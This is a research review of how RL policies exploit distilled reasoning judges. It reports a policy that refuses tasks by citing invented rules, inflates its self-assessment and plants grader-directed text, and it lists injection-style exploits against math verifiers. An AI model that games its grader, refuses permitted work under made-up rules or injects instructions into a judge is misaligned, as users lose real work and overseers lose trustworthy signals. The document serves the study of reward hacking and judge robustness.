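- **No answer key:** When Kimi-K2.6 did not see the right answer, the rate still rose from 28.8% to 46.2%.
- **Changed tone:** After they rewrote the steps to swap the tone, a gap of 18.6 points remained.
- **A clinical expert:** In a blinded check of 150 steps, the expert found errors in 27.4% of the original model's steps, 40.7% of the distilled model's and 2.4% of the teacher's. The sample is small, but the order is the same.

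Even among questions that the model answered correctly both before and after distillation, the error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5%.

The accuracy gain came mostly from questions where the original model's second choice was the right answer. Distillation moved enough votes to put that answer first, which could happen without any improvement in medical reasoning. Jiang and colleagues also cite 2024 experiments by Wadhwa and colleagues, in which student models still benefited from traces that were shuffled, placed after the answer or cut down to a few key tokens.

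They expect the problem to arise when a short answer leaves most of the explanation unchecked, when the student is capable enough to imitate expert writing, and when the claims need knowledge that the answer doesn't test. A judge's score is a short answer of this kind, since many different traces can lead to a 7. But a judge can check some claims, such as whether an essay has the requested length, by reading the text it is grading. A student model answering medical questions has to recall most of its facts. A distilled judge might therefore make fewer false claims when it grades an essay's structure than when it grades the facts in a medical answer.

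The effect also depends on the student. Error rates rose by almost 20 points for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student, but by 6.4 points for a 14-billion one and 7.8 for a 32-billion one. They fell for Mistral-7B, which was much weaker to begin with. The medical figures therefore can't be applied to judges, whose traces would need their own audit.

A trace can also be factually accurate and still misrepresent why the judge chose its verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested for this with a dataset of 1,000 summaries. Judges ranked a summary by a language model against one by a traditional system that extracts sentences from the original text, then explained the ranking. The summaries stayed the same across five labeling conditions: no labels, true labels showing which system wrote each summary, swapped labels, an official-looking badge that carried no information,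 and swapped labels followed by the true ones.

Since the texts were identical, a systematic change in the ranking or the explanation had to come from the labels. The most telling cases are those in which swapped labels left the ranking unchanged. For these, the researchers measured how far the explanation had moved:

shift = (1 − cosine similarity of the two explanations) / 2

The similarity is computed on embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. A shift of 0 means the explanations are the same, and a shift of 1 is the largest possible. Random changes in wording can also cause a shift, so a second measure records whether the explanation leans towards the description of the favoured label. A judge that reaches the same ranking but changes its reasons to fit a false label is rationalising.

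Tapwal and colleagues found substantial rationalisation when labels were swapped or answers carried uninformative badges. Longer or more confident wording could also change both rankings and explanations. They did not study distillation, but their result raises a problem for it. If a teacher's trace gives reasons that did not determine its score, the student learns to repeat those reasons. It still has to infer the real cause from the answers and scores, as a student trained on verdicts alone would.

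Writing the trace before the verdict gives the judge less opportunity to rationalise, but it can still form a preference early and write a trace that supports it. Tapwal and colleagues reduced this problem with a stricter procedure. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, citing passages from the source. It cannot edit these notes later and must score and rank the summaries from them alone. This made rankings and explanations much less sensitive to the labels. The RM-R1 format applies a similar but weaker constraint, requiring the judge to quote or summarise both answers before it decides. The judge can still choose quotations that suit a preference it has already formed.

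## What happens when a policy is trained against a distilled judge?

Liu and colleagues report that, with enough training, a policy can earn high scores from both a distilled judge and that judge's teacher. They also report that a policy trained against a non-reasoning or RL-only judge earns high scores only from that judge, while its scores from the teacher fall.

### The training runs

The researchers started from three chat models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from Meta, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct from Alibaba. They picked the first two because related work often uses them, and the third because it is strong for its size. None of the three writes a reasoning trace before answering.

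The training prompts were about 117,000 Tulu 3 instructions that no judge had trained on. GRPO sampled eight answers of up to 2,048 tokens for each prompt, and the longest runs took about 1,200 steps. At various points in each run, the policy answered 1,000 held-out prompts. The training judge and the teacher both scored these answers, so any gap between their scores reflects a difference between the judges.

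A training run gives the policy many chances to find a judge's mistakes. With a batch size of 1,024, a full run involves about 1.2 million graded answers if the batch size counts answers, or almost 10 million if it counts prompts. Even at the lower figure, an odd kind of answer that the starting policy writes once in 100,000 attempts would appear about 12 times without training making it more likely.

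### Policies trained against non-reasoning judges

Liu and colleagues trained all three policies against non-reasoning judges of 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Most of the policies eventually got the highest possible score, 9, from the judge they were trained against. The teacher's scores for the policies peaked and then dropped sharply, and by the end of training every policy was severely exploiting its judge. With a larger judge, the drop generally came later and the peak was higher, but none of the judges prevented the drop.

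On maths problems, Wang found a similar effect of size using a 0.5-billion-parameter policy and three Qwen2.5 models as judges, none specially trained for the role. He set each judge's threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers at the start.

| Judge's parameters | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% |
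| 3 billion | 27% | 86% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 47% |

After 100 steps of training, the largest judge was accepting wrong answers about as often as the smallest had at the start.

One common remedy is to keep the policy close to its starting point. The developer subtracts a penalty from the policy's training objective, equal to a chosen weight times the KL divergence from the starting policy. Liu and colleagues tried this with the Llama policy and their 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, using weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The teacher's score showed the same pattern of exploitation at every weight. Gao and colleagues had likewise found that the penalty brought no measurable gain in the gold score. (The paper says that policies reached high training scores when the weight was above 0.01. It may mean below, since a heavier penalty should make high scores harder to reach.)

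### Policies trained against distilled judges

Policies trained against the distilled judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters also reached nearly the highest possible training scores. This time, the teacher's score rose too. It climbed slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and much faster after that. Liu and colleagues suggest that the policies had by then explored enough to find an effective strategy for getting high scores.

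A sharp rise like this can come from a strategy that has been spreading gradually. Suppose each training step raises the odds of a certain kind of answer by 2%. If it starts at one answer in 100,000, it takes about 350 steps to reach 1% of answers, and even then it would hardly affect the average score. It reaches half of all answers only about 230 steps later. Real training is less regular, because a rare answer gets no reinforcement in steps where the policy doesn't write it, but the early growth would be just as hard to see.

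The length of a run therefore matters a great deal. If Liu and colleagues had stopped at 500 steps, they would have seen only the slow climb. But step counts are hard to compare across studies because the number of graded answers per step varies. Wang's longest runs had 250 steps with 64 graded answers each, or 16,000 in total. Liu and colleagues' runs passed that total within their first 16 steps, even by the lower count. Short runs with small batches may end too early to show whether a judge withstands heavy optimisation.

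### What made the difference

Unlike a non-reasoning judge, a distilled judge writes a trace before each verdict, has been trained with reinforcement learning, and has learned from the teacher's reasoning. Liu and colleagues trained policies against several other judges to find out which of these differences matters.

The RL-only judges write reasoning traces but were not trained on the teacher's. Policies exploited them much as they had exploited the non-reasoning judges. Writing traces and training with reinforcement learning were therefore not enough to keep the teacher's score up, and Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the teacher's reasoning is essential.

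The RL-only runs also make noise in the judge's scores an unlikely explanation. A reasoning judge's score for an answer varies with the trace it happens to write, which could slow a policy's search for exploits. But the RL-only judges are noisy in the same way, and policies exploited them anyway.

As a baseline, Liu and colleagues used the original Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge without fine-tuning it. Its scores for the policies rose quickly, but the teacher's scores improved only slightly and did not reach the high levels achieved with the distilled version. This suggests that RL-only training had not simply spoiled reasoning that was already good enough.

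A judge can also get the teacher's knowledge through rubrics. But policies still exploited the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge that had the teacher's rubrics during both its own training and grading. This may be because a rubric describes what a good answer should contain, while a trace shows the teacher applying its standards to a particular answer, including the answer's flaws. But the judge also had no chance to reason about the rubrics, and no run combined them with a judge that writes traces.

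Longer traces led to better results. Liu and colleagues trained policies against two 8-billion-parameter judges, one trained on the teacher's low-effort traces and the other on its medium-effort traces. Policies reached high training scores faster against the low-effort judge and exploited it more severely. The medium-effort judge produced stronger policies, especially from Qwen2.5, though on average they fell short of those trained against the high-effort judge. Longer traces may have helped by giving the judge more of the teacher's reasoning to learn from or more room to work through an answer when grading, and this comparison can't separate the two. The low-effort judge also had fewer training examples.

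Distillation also seems to need a large enough student. When a policy was trained against a distilled judge with 1.7 billion parameters, the teacher's score for the policy peaked higher and later fell less than it did with a non-reasoning judge of the same size. The score still fell, so the teacher's traces helped this judge but didn't make it hard enough to exploit.

Finally, Liu and colleagues checked whether the result depends on scoring answers from 0 to 9 by training the Llama policy against pairwise judges with 8 billion parameters. Each comparison has one winner, so the average reward within a group never changes, and they tracked progress by comparing the policy's answers with those of a fixed baseline, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The policy trained with the reasoning judge did well against GPT-4o when the teacher compared their answers, while the one trained with the non-reasoning judge severely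 exploited its judge. The contrast therefore holds in both formats, but Liu and colleagues did not test an RL-only pairwise judge, so it is unclear whether the traces were again responsible.

All the distilled judges that graded policies had also been through reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether distillation alone would have been enough. Reinforcement learning mainly fixed malformed outputs, which suggests that it mattered less than the traces. But a judge that fails to return a valid score for 5–10% of answers could disturb a policy's training in other ways.

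### Agreement did not predict the outcome

Liu and colleagues chose how long to train each judge by its validation performance, which is a sensible way to get a judge that agrees with its teacher. The table sorts their pointwise judges by agreement with the teacher on the 738 test examples.

| Judge | Parameters | Alpha × 100 | Teacher's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, with rubrics | 14 billion | 89.72 | Collapse |
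| Distilled, high effort | 8 billion | 89.34 | Rise to a high level |
| Non-reasoning | 8 billion | 87.83 | Collapse |
| Non-reasoning | 14 billion | 87.82 | Collapse |
| Non-reasoning | 4 billion | 87.00 | Collapse |
| RL-only | 8 billion | 85.99 | Collapse |
| Distilled, medium effort | 8 billion | 85.99 | Better than low effort, worse than high |
| Distilled, high effort | 4 billion | 85.94 | Rise to a high level |
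| Distilled, high effort | 1.7 billion | 85.49 | Rise, then decline |
| RL-only | 4 billion | 85.10 | Collapse |
| Non-reasoning | 1.7 billion | 83.47 | Collapse |
| Distilled, low effort | 8 billion | 79.88 | More exploitation than with medium effort |
| Reasoning, not fine-tuned | 4 billion | 53.13 | Improve slightly |

Policies exploited the judge that agreed most closely with the teacher, a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge. Its agreement was 87.82, against 85.94 for the 4-billion-parameter distilled judge, but the teacher gave high ratings only to policies trained against the distilled judge. Three judges had agreement of 85.94 or 85.99, yet each affected the policies differently.

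Small differences in this table mean little, because the paper gives two values, 89.34 and 88.73, for what appears to be the same 8-billion-parameter distilled judge. The argument doesn't depend on the exact ranking. If agreement were a good predictor of how a judge affects the policies trained against it, judges with nearly equal agreement should have had similar effects.

The pairwise results are less clear on this point. The reasoning judge had both the higher agreement and the better outcome there, so agreement would have predicted the result correctly.

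*R-Align* reports a similar mismatch in an independent experiment. It compares Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B, a specialised reasoning judge, and finds that their accuracies differ by at most 0.6 percentage points on three benchmarks for judges. It then trains a Qwen3-8B policy against each judge, and the reward rises steadily in both runs. The policy trained against Qwen3-14B keeps improving on outside tests that include maths, science and coding, but the performance of the one trained against RRM-32B collapses on the same tests.

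The two judges differed in how well they explained their correct verdicts. The researchers had Google's Gemini-3-Pro check whether the explanation behind each correct verdict matched a reference explanation. Depending on the benchmark, the explanation failed this check for 37% to 62% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 20% to 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Across all the judges the researchers tested in training, the quality of the resulting policies correlated only weakly with the judge's accuracy (0.22 to 0.38) but strongly with the share of its verdicts that were both correct and well explained (0.92 to 0.96).

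These correlations fit the idea that a judge needs to learn the right reasons as well as the right verdicts. But they come from only a handful of judges, several of which are versions of the same model, and one pair shows the opposite pattern. When the researchers trained Qwen3-14B with a reward for correct verdicts alone, the share of its verdicts that were both correct and well explained fell from 44.5% to 40.1% on one benchmark. Yet the policy trained against it scored slightly higher on average, at 59.4 compared with 59.1.

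A static measure can still be informative when judges differ a lot. Wang measured the chance that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, which ranged from 68% to 89% across 12 pairings of policy and judge. Where this chance was higher, policies fooled the judge less (a rank correlation of −0.69, with a wide margin of error). The measure was much less useful for judges with similar scores. Three judges from different families scored between 83% and 84% with the same policy, but late in training they accepted 76%, 86% and 89% of its wrong answers.

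Most of the fine-tuned judges in Liu and colleagues' study have similar alpha scores. A low alpha would be a good reason to reject a judge, but alpha is little help in choosing which judge to train with when they all score between 85 and 90.

### The cost of a reasoning judge

Training a policy against a reasoning judge takes a lot of compute because the judge has to write a trace for every answer the policy produces. Liu and colleagues used four nodes for the judge and four for the policy, with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs per node. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or 7,680 GPU-hours, half of them for grading. Based on the researchers' figures for judge training, grading a single policy's answers took roughly 2.5 to 5 times as much compute as training the judge.

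Pairwise judging takes about six times as long on the same hardware, and 1,200 steps would take about a month. Liu and colleagues therefore limited it to one policy and one judge size.

A developer could save money by using a non-reasoning judge and stopping training before the teacher's scores for the policy start to fall. Grading occasional samples with the teacher would show when to stop, if the teacher's scores can be trusted.

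### How far the result goes

The cost may also explain why the evidence is limited. Two sizes of distilled judge and three starting policies allow at most six runs of the main experiment, and Liu and colleagues report no repeats with different random seeds. Repeats matter here because the result depends on a policy discovering a strategy, and a second run might discover it at another step, find a different one, or find none within 1,200 steps. The starting policy also seems to matter, since the two Qwen policies did not match the Llama policy's performance on an outside benchmark. Liu and colleagues suggest that differences between the starting models explain this, but did not test it.

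All the judges are Qwen3 models that learned from gpt-oss-120b. Another teacher might produce traces that are harder to learn from, or have weaknesses that are easier for a policy to find. The study also did not train a policy directly against gpt-oss-120b, so it does not show whether the distilled judges lead policies to the same behaviour as the teacher.

Using gpt-oss-120b to measure success is a more basic problem. *R-Align* also tested this model as a judge and found that 16% to 41% of its correct verdicts came with explanations that didn't match the reference. A judge trained on its traces can pick up its errors, and a policy that finds a shared error raises its scores from both judges. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from their Llama policy, which was trained against the 4-billion-parameter distilled judge. The policy consistently refused the tasks and misled gpt-oss-120b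 into approving the refusals, so its high scores from that model were not evidence of better answers.

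## Why did the gold-standard judge reward bad answers?

The Llama policy's refusals scored well because each one cited an invented rule, and the teacher, gpt-oss-120b, graded them as if the rules were real. The distilled judge did the same, so the policy was exploiting an error that both judges share.

### What the policy wrote

Liu and colleagues give an example from training step 1,100. The prompt asked for an essay of at least 350 words on which habits to change in order to succeed. The policy declined and claimed that a rule forbade such writing. It then made up a rule to fit this request and praised its own answer. Liu and colleagues found the same strategy throughout the outputs they inspected. They describe it as a mixture of needless refusal, inflated self-assessment and prompt injection, which is text placed in an answer that the judge may mistake for part of its instructions.

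The teacher's reasoning trace shows why it gave the refusal a 9, the highest score. The teacher restates the request, then cites the invented rule as if it applied. From that rule it logically concludes that the request is forbidden and refusing is correct, and it notes that this refusal gives a reason and offers other help. It considers the grading instruction that an answer should contain neither more nor less than the user asked for, but sets it aside because the essay is supposedly forbidden. It also finds no adversarial content.

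The judge had enough information to detect the problem, because it received the grading instructions, the user's request and the answer, and only the answer mentioned the rule. But once the judge had treated the rule as valid in its trace, more reasoning of the same kind would not have helped, because every later step depended on the rule.

### Warnings in the judge's prompt

The grading instructions already contained the rule against answers designed to win a high score. They also marked where the answer began and ended, so the judge could tell it apart from the instructions.

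After finding the exploit, Liu and colleagues changed the prompt's format, content and structure. They added rules against this specific pattern and also put rules in the system prompt, which models learn to prioritize over other text. gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect the pattern, although OpenAI had trained it with prompt injection in mind. The paper doesn't report how many prompts the researchers tried or how often each one failed, so some of the warnings may have helped a little.

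The original warning was in place throughout the policy's training. Any answer that triggered it got a low score and became less likely, so training favoured exploits that didn't trigger it. The policy wasn't trained against the later warnings, so their failure suggests that the exploit doesn't depend on the exact wording of the prompt. This may be because a judge that treats the invented rule as real will classify the answer as a correct refusal, to which a warning about cheating doesn't apply.

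### The same policies under another judge

The policies also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, where Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge. This suggests that the exploit was not just a quirk of gpt-oss-120b. In this benchmark, the judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The baseline is Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for the 250 creative writing prompts and OpenAI's o3-mini for the 500 hard prompts on topics such as software engineering and maths. The score is roughly the percentage of comparisons a model wins, adjusted for differences in style such as length and formatting.

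| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama policy, pairwise distilled judge (8 billion) | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama policy, pointwise distilled judge (4 billion) | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4 | 8.2 |

By these scores, an 8-billion-parameter policy writes almost as well as o3, then one of OpenAI's best reasoning models. GPT-4.1 rated the pairwise policy well above its own answers. A real improvement of this size is hard to believe, because Nemotron, a Llama 3.1 model almost nine times as large, scored only 36.4 and 8.2. Without the style adjustment, the pairwise policy beat every other model on both creative writing (99.2) and hard prompts (97.2).

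The pairwise policy instead added invented requirements to the task, which its own answer met and the competing answer might not, and repeatedly praised itself. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own. Both strategies therefore exploit the judge's tendency to accept an answer's claims about the task.

The pointwise policy did much worse on hard prompts. The judge is instructed to write its own answer to these prompts first, and having just solved a problem may make it less likely to believe that solving it is forbidden. But the pairwise policy scored 86.2 under the same instructions, so answering first doesn't reliably protect a judge. The different tasks and baseline could also explain the gap.

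Liu and colleagues don't report benchmark scores for the two Qwen policies, which did less well than the Llama policy, or describe how the Qwen policies earned high scores from the teacher. The detailed evidence about exploits therefore comes only from the Llama policy.

### Copying errors and the teacher's own errors

The following explanation is an interpretation of these results, and Liu and colleagues don't present them this way. Let S be the student judge's score for an answer, T the teacher's score, and Q the score that the answer deserves. Then

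S − Q = (S − T) + (T − Q)

The equation is always true because T cancels out. It splits the student's total error into a copying error, S − T, and the teacher's own error, T − Q. Distillation can reduce the copying error but not the teacher's error, because the traces and scores contain no independent information about Q. The later reinforcement learning stage doesn't reduce the teacher's error either, since it rewards the student for matching T.

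Suppose a policy can write three kinds of answer, and that one judge learned only from the teacher's scores while another also learned from its reasoning traces.

| Kind of answer | Q | T | S, scores-only judge | S, distilled judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Exploits a flaw that the teacher lacks | 1 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Exploits a flaw that the teacher has | 1 | 9 | 7 | 9 |

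With the scores-only judge, the second kind of answer earns the most. The judge's total error on it is 9 − 1 = 8, all of it copying error. As the policy shifts from honest attempts to these answers, the teacher's score falls from 6 to 1. With the distilled judge, the second kind earns only 3, less than an honest attempt, so training discourages it. The third kind earns 9. The judge's total error on it is also 8, but all of it is the teacher's own error. As the policy shifts to these answers, the teacher's score rises from 6 to 9 while quality falls from 6 to 1.

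Liu and colleagues observed these two patterns in training. The 1.7-billion-parameter distilled judge falls between them. The teacher's score for policies trained against it rose and later fell, as we would expect if the judge still made errors in copying the teacher that were large enough to exploit.

A policy can exploit the teacher's errors only if the teacher overrates some kinds of answers more than others. If the teacher gave every answer two points too many, GRPO's advantages would stay the same. Producing an overrated kind of answer can also be easier than writing a better one. A small model that may be unable to write a much better essay can still refuse almost any request in the same way.

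A weakness of this explanation is that the distilled judges did not clearly agree with the teacher more than the non-reasoning judges did on the fixed test set. For the explanation to hold, the copying error must have shrunk on the unusual answers that a policy finds in training, which the test set hardly covers. Liu and colleagues could check this by giving the distilled judge the answers that the non-reasoning judges scored too highly. If the explanation is right, the distilled judge should score them about as low as the teacher does.

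Wang provides some indirect support. He took wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges in training and had a Llama judge of 3 billion parameters grade them. He measured the result as

fooled fraction = (share accepted − starting share) / (1 − starting share)

where the starting share is the proportion of wrong answers that the judge accepted before any training. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the judge accepts every wrong answer. Answers that had fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge hardly fooled the Llama judge, with values of 0.05 and −0.18 for the two policies. Answers that had fooled the 3- and 7-billion-parameter judges did so somewhat more, with values from 0.07 to 0.36. This is what one would expect if weak judges make many errors of their own, while the errors left in better judges are more widely shared. However, Wang's judges had no special training, and some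 of the answers from the 7-billion-parameter runs were actually correct and had been misread as wrong.

### Do students inherit a teacher's weaknesses?

The interpretation assumes that a student can pick up a weakness from traces that contain no visible mistakes. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, found that this happens in models that solve maths problems. They let a model start on a problem it could solve, then inserted part of its reasoning about a different problem to test whether it could recover from the distraction. A robust model discards the irrelevant text and returns to the original problem.

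The ability to recover from distractions had little to do with ordinary accuracy. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average on maths benchmarks of the 15 models tested, at 82.6%, but recovered only 33.4% of the time on a shared set of problems. QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B had similar averages but recovered 79.7% and 71.8% of the time. Li and Goyal fine-tuned small Qwen2.5 models on these three models' traces, using only traces that reached the right answer. The models trained on AM-Thinking-32B's traces did about as well on maths as the others but were significantly worse at recovering from distractions.

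Filtering traces by their final answer therefore did not remove the weakness. The weakness seems to come from how the teacher reasons, which a student can learn even from correct solutions. A distilled judge could similarly learn to reason from a claim in an answer without checking it, even if every score in its training data was right.

Li and Goyal then trained the weak students further with GRPO, and the gap in recovery disappeared. They suggest that reinforcement learning helped because it exposes a model to its own failed attempts and rewards it for recovering. Liu and colleagues' judges also went through GRPO after distillation, but with a different reward. A maths student that follows a distraction gets the answer wrong and loses the reward, whereas a judge that accepts an invented rule gets the full reward if its teacher accepts the rule too.

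Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, provide weaker evidence. They compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with chat models without that training. Under neutral instructions, the distilled models gave stereotyped responses 10.50% of the time, compared with 4.91% for the chat models. They also refused 32.00% of harmless questions about right and wrong, compared with 0.52%. The researchers suggest that distillation can pass on or amplify a teacher's biases. But they didn't include the teachers in the comparison, so the distilled models may have developed these problems during training rather than inherited them.

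The other results don't settle the matter. Models trained by reinforcement learning gave stereotyped responses even more often, at 14.40%, which suggests that no teacher is needed, although at least one of them, DeepScaleR-1.5B, started from a model already distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Distillation also improved some behaviour. When the prompt included examples that encouraged models to reveal personal data, the distilled models revealed it 49.70% of the time, compared with 96.53% for the chat models.

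In 2016, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues showed that an attacker who can only see an image classifier's outputs can train a substitute on them, find images that fool the substitute, and use those images to fool the original. A policy trained against a distilled judge does something similar, with the judge as the substitute and the teacher as the original. Papernot and colleagues had also proposed "defensive distillation", which aims to make a classifier harder to attack by training it on another classifier's output probabilities. It stopped the attacks of the time, but Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner soon broke it with stronger ones. The parallel is loose, because those attacks use detailed knowledge of the model they are run on to make tiny changes to images, whereas a policy sees only scores and writes whole answers.

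### Other explanations

The weakness could be specific to gpt-oss-120b. In the published trace, the model judges a refusal by what the rules allow. If it often reasons this way, the judges trained on its traces would have learned the same habit, and inventing a rule would be an effective way to exploit them. One trace is little evidence of a general habit, though. The habit also can't explain everything, because the pairwise policy succeeded with invented requirements, and these worked on GPT-4.1 too. But OpenAI made both models, so they may share weaknesses that other developers' models lack.

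Alternatively, most judges may rate refusals too highly. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compared the verdicts of GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B with those of human users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Both judges rated refusals on ethical grounds more favourably than the users did, but there was no such difference for refusals on technical grounds, such as a missing capability. The Llama policy's refusals resemble the ethical kind, since they cite a rule about what is allowed. However, Pasch studied ordinary refusals, so the result doesn't show that most judges would accept an invented rule.

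If the weakness is common to most judges, the Qwen3 models probably had it before distillation. Policies trained against the RL-only judges or the original Qwen3-4B should then have been able to exploit it and score highly with the teacher too, but they did not. These judges probably had other flaws that were easier to find, and once a policy earns high scores, training puts little pressure on it to find more. So a common weakness would still fit the idea that distillation removes the easier exploits and leaves the shared ones.

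The starting policy may matter too. A policy can learn only from answers it writes, so a model that refuses more often at the start has more chances to be rewarded for refusing. Suppose Llama writes an unjustified refusal once in 1,000 answers and Qwen once in 100,000. With 1,024 answers per step, Llama would produce about one per step and Qwen about one every 100 steps. Liu and colleagues don't report how often their starting models refused.

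Lyu and colleagues used this kind of calculation to plan their experiments. Their fine-tuned policies produced a chosen exploit in about 4% of answers, and they looked for judges that accepted at least one exploit about 10% of the time. These rates gave about one rewarded exploit per training step. They decided against training with another judge because they expected fewer than 0.17 rewarded exploits per step.

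### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could distil judges from two teachers made by different developers, such as gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1, and train a Llama policy and a Qwen policy against each judge. Both teachers and a judge from a third developer would grade the policies' answers, and human raters would grade them to estimate Q.

If policies invent rules only when the judge learned from gpt-oss-120b, and DeepSeek-R1 scores those answers low, the weakness comes from that teacher. If the same kind of exploit appears with both teachers and also gets high scores from the third judge, the weakness is common to many judges. If only the Llama policies develop it, regardless of the judge's teacher, the starting policy is at least part of the cause. A further run could then follow Lyu and colleagues by fine-tuning a Qwen policy to produce the exploit occasionally before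 training. If the exploit then becomes more common, Qwen had not discovered it on its own. If it disappears, Llama may be better at writing refusals that judges accept.

Liu and colleagues have already completed the gpt-oss-120b half of this design, apart from the human grading. The other half would need two more training runs, which would take about 15,000 GPU-hours in total at the speed they reported. Repeating each run to rule out chance would take more.

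A first test, without any training, could have other judges grade the Llama policy's saved answers, including the original Qwen3-4B and the RL-only judge built from it. If both score the refusals low and the distilled judge scores them high, the distilled judge probably learned the weakness from the teacher's traces. If the original Qwen3-4B also scores them high, the weakness was there before training on the traces.

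## Can fine-tuning make a judge more accurate and easier to exploit?

Fine-tuning can make a judge both more accurate and easier to exploit. In maths, where researchers can check a judge against an answer key, one fine-tuned verifier graded ordinary answers more accurately than the model it was fine-tuned from, but policies exploited it more. Other fine-tuned verifiers have resisted exploitation well, so the result seems to depend on the kind of fine-tuning.

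### A verifier trained on its own traces

Simple rules can check most maths answers, but they often reject correct answers in an unexpected form, such as 45° instead of π/4. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based checkers on a strong model's answers. Nearly everything the checkers accepted was correct, but on the hardest dataset one of them rejected 22% of the correct answers. The researchers therefore built a hybrid verifier, in which a language model rechecks any answer the rules reject. The language model receives the reference answer, so it only has to decide whether the two answers are equivalent.

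For this role they first used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with no training as a judge. They then fine-tuned it to make R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B:

1. A model with 32 billion parameters wrote eight answers to each of 1,000 maths problems.
2. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference and labelled it correct or incorrect.
3. The small model wrote eight evaluations of each answer.
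4. The researchers discarded duplicates and evaluations whose verdict differed from GPT-4o's, then fine-tuned the small model on the remaining 20,000 or so.

The small model was fine-tuned on its own reasoning traces, with labels from a stronger judge. This is closer to the filtering used for DeepSeek-GRM than to distillation. The study can therefore show that fine-tuning sometimes makes a judge easier to exploit, but not that training on a stronger judge's traces would.

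Fine-tuning improved accuracy. On answers that the rules had rejected, precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) rose from 0.68 to 0.73. Recall (the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts) rose from 0.49 to 0.62.

### What happened in training

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO against each hybrid verifier. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o graded the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems against the reference answers, and these grades were not used in the reward. With the original small model as verifier, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grades. The policy averaged 57.3% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0% using the rules alone.

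With the fine-tuned verifier, the reward surged after about 450 steps while GPT-4o's grades fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long string of random characters. Its best checkpoint averaged only 55.6%. The same thing happened after about 400 steps on a second maths dataset and after about 200 steps on a dataset of mostly science questions. On the second maths dataset, the best checkpoint scored 55.5%, compared with 58.7% with the rules alone.

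In a published trace, the verifier accepted one of these answers, a single symbol, because it mistook the symbol for notation containing the reference answer. It then reasoned, correctly, that an answer written that way would be equivalent to the reference. gpt-oss-120b made a similar mistake when it accepted the Llama policy's invented rule.

The researchers then tested 13 kinds of exploit on 471 problems. On average, the original model accepted 12.3% of them and the fine-tuned verifier 18.8%. The rate rose for 11 kinds and fell for two:

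| Kind of answer | Accepted before fine-tuning | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Text posing as a system message | 1.7% | 32.5% |
| An instruction to the grader | 10.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim of authority that the answer is correct | 21.7% | 35.0% |
| Symbols only | 23.6% | 29.5% |
| Random characters | 20.8% | 10.6% |
| One short phrase repeated | 8.5% | 5.5% |

The policy used random characters, among other exploits, even though the verifier had become half as likely to accept them. A few random strings can work much better than the average one, and a policy can learn to produce those.

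However, the comparison is flawed because the two models received different prompts. The original model's prompt told it to reject nonsensical answers such as random strings. The fine-tuned verifier's prompt included the maths problem but not this instruction. Some of the added vulnerability may therefore come from the prompt. Lyu and colleagues used the same two prompts in their later experiments, and nobody has yet tested both models with both prompts. The training data may also have contributed, since it consisted of a capable model's attempts at the problems and probably included few or no degenerate answers from which the verifier could learn.

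### Exposure

The original model also accepted many exploits, yet the policy didn't exploit it. Huang and colleagues suspected that their policy was too weak to find its flaws. Lyu and colleagues give a more exact explanation. A policy can learn an exploit only if it sometimes writes it and the judge sometimes accepts it. They call the expected number of rewarded exploits per training step the exposure:

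exposure = answers per step × propensity × false-positive rate

The propensity is the share of the policy's answers that contain the exploit. The false-positive rate here is the share of problems on which the judge accepts the exploit.

Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step and 4% of them, or about ten, consist of a single symbol. The fine-tuned verifier accepts this answer on 63% of problems, so it would accept about 6.5 of them per step on average. The original model accepts it on 13% of problems, so it would accept about 1.3.

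Lyu and colleagues tested this idea with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the policy. Before fine-tuning, it wrote a degenerate answer in only 19 of 174,760 attempts, too rarely to learn from. They therefore took 2,000 of its own correct answers, replaced about a quarter of them with 14 kinds of degenerate answer, and fine-tuned it on the result. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these shares across three versions of the policy, so that a kind that was rare in one version was common in another, while the judge's weaknesses stayed the same.

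They then ran GRPO 36 times for 300 steps, using seven judges. A hidden answer key showed which answers were really correct. In 12 runs, the policy began to exploit its judge:

| Prediction | First exploit named correctly |
|---|---|
| Highest exposure | 12 of 12 |
| Highest false-positive rate | 6 of 12 |
| Highest propensity | 2 of 12 |

No kind of answer with an exposure below 1.92 became common in these runs. The three control runs, which started from a policy without planted exploits, remained free of exploits.

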